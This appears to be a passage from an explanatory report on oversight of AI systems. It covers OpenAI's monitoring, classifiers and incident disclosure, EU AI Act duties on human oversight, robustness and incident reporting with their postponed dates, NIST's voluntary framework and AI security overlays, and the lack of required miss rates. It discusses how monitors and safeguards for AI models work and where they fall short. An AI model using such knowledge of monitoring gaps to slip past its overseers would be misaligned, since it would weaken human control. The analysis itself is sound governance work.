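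After a release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users who misuse models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or try to copy the models' capabilities. The agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts. Two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, give vetted users stronger capabilities.

OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, harmful or not, and discloses it where it considers disclosure possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides.

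Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the same group recommends safeguards before a release, but leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. The group therefore resembles a risk function without a veto. If executives eager to release a product overrule it, only the board committee can still object.

An outsider can check parts of this design:

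| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider can check | What only OpenAI can know |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers block dangerous requests | Whether they block a set of test requests | How many real ones they miss |
| Outsiders test the most capable models | The reports that testers publish | What the testers found but could not publish |
| Monitoring covers most uses | Very little | Which uses it leaves out and how much it misses |
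| OpenAI discloses incidents | The incidents it has disclosed | How many it found and kept private |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also reports the third claim, which covers both internal and external uses. "Most" could mean 60 per cent of traffic or 99 per cent.

The number of disclosed incidents is also hard to interpret. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company disclosed six in September 2026 as it introduced a new internal reporting process. Those six might be nearly all of OpenAI's incidents or only a few, and a higher number next year could result from worse safeguards or more thorough detection. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

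### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Paying invoices is not on the list, so the invoice company would probably have no legal duty to meet the requirements, but it could use them as a checklist.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

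Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This partly answers Green's objection that human reviewers serve as scapegoats, but a company can comply without showing how many errors its reviewers catch.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. It must also resist attacks, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make the model fail.

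Once a system is on the market, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier, as National Law Review reports. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it postponed the bulk of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 14 and 15. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

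| Kind of high-risk system | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A few other rules took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern new prohibitions and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to the list from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The duties to monitor and report, in Articles 72 and 73, are outside Chapter III. They will probably still have little effect before the new dates, because Chapter III contains the rules that define a high-risk system.

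Systems already on the market by then will mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. This could discourage providers from improving old systems, since a large enough improvement would bring the whole system under the Act.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Many have also signed a code of practice. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices, including incident response, meet the code and a similar law in California.

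### NIST's voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that an organisation assign responsibility for deactivating a system that behaves in ways that don't fit its intended use, and evaluate whether its own measurements work. The framework is voluntary, and NIST says companies may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

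NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. It plans "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five: language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The invoice company would need at least the one for agents.

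NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. But in October 2026, the latest document on the project's page was still its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a January outline of what the draft on predictive systems would contain. The project changed its name that October because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq reports that NIST has also asked for advice on how to measure and improve the security of agents.

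The overlays are narrower than the EU's requirements. They protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they should help more against attackers than against a legitimate invoice in an unfamiliar layout. But they should be more precise about what an engineer needs to install.

Britain has chosen a voluntary approach too. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several practices used to oversee the most capable systems. The institute wants to work with the industry to develop better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to make them compulsory.

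### The missing numbers

Neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework sets a maximum miss rate. Article 15 of the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. OpenAI's account, as 日本時事新聞 reports it, gives a time for stopping research models but no miss rate for the safeguards on released models.

There is no limit on how long detection may take either. The 15 days in Article 73 begin when the provider learns of an incident, so a provider that takes six months to notice one can still report it on time. None of the three limits how many legitimate cases the layers may block or how far their misses may overlap.

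Regulators could require each provider to measure its miss rate, false alarm rate and response times and give the figures to its customers, as Article 15 already does for accuracy. The invoice company, for example, could calculate its miss rate from its 120 planted forgeries. A single limit for all providers would make little sense, because a miss rate that is tolerable for sorting newsletters would be far too high for payments.
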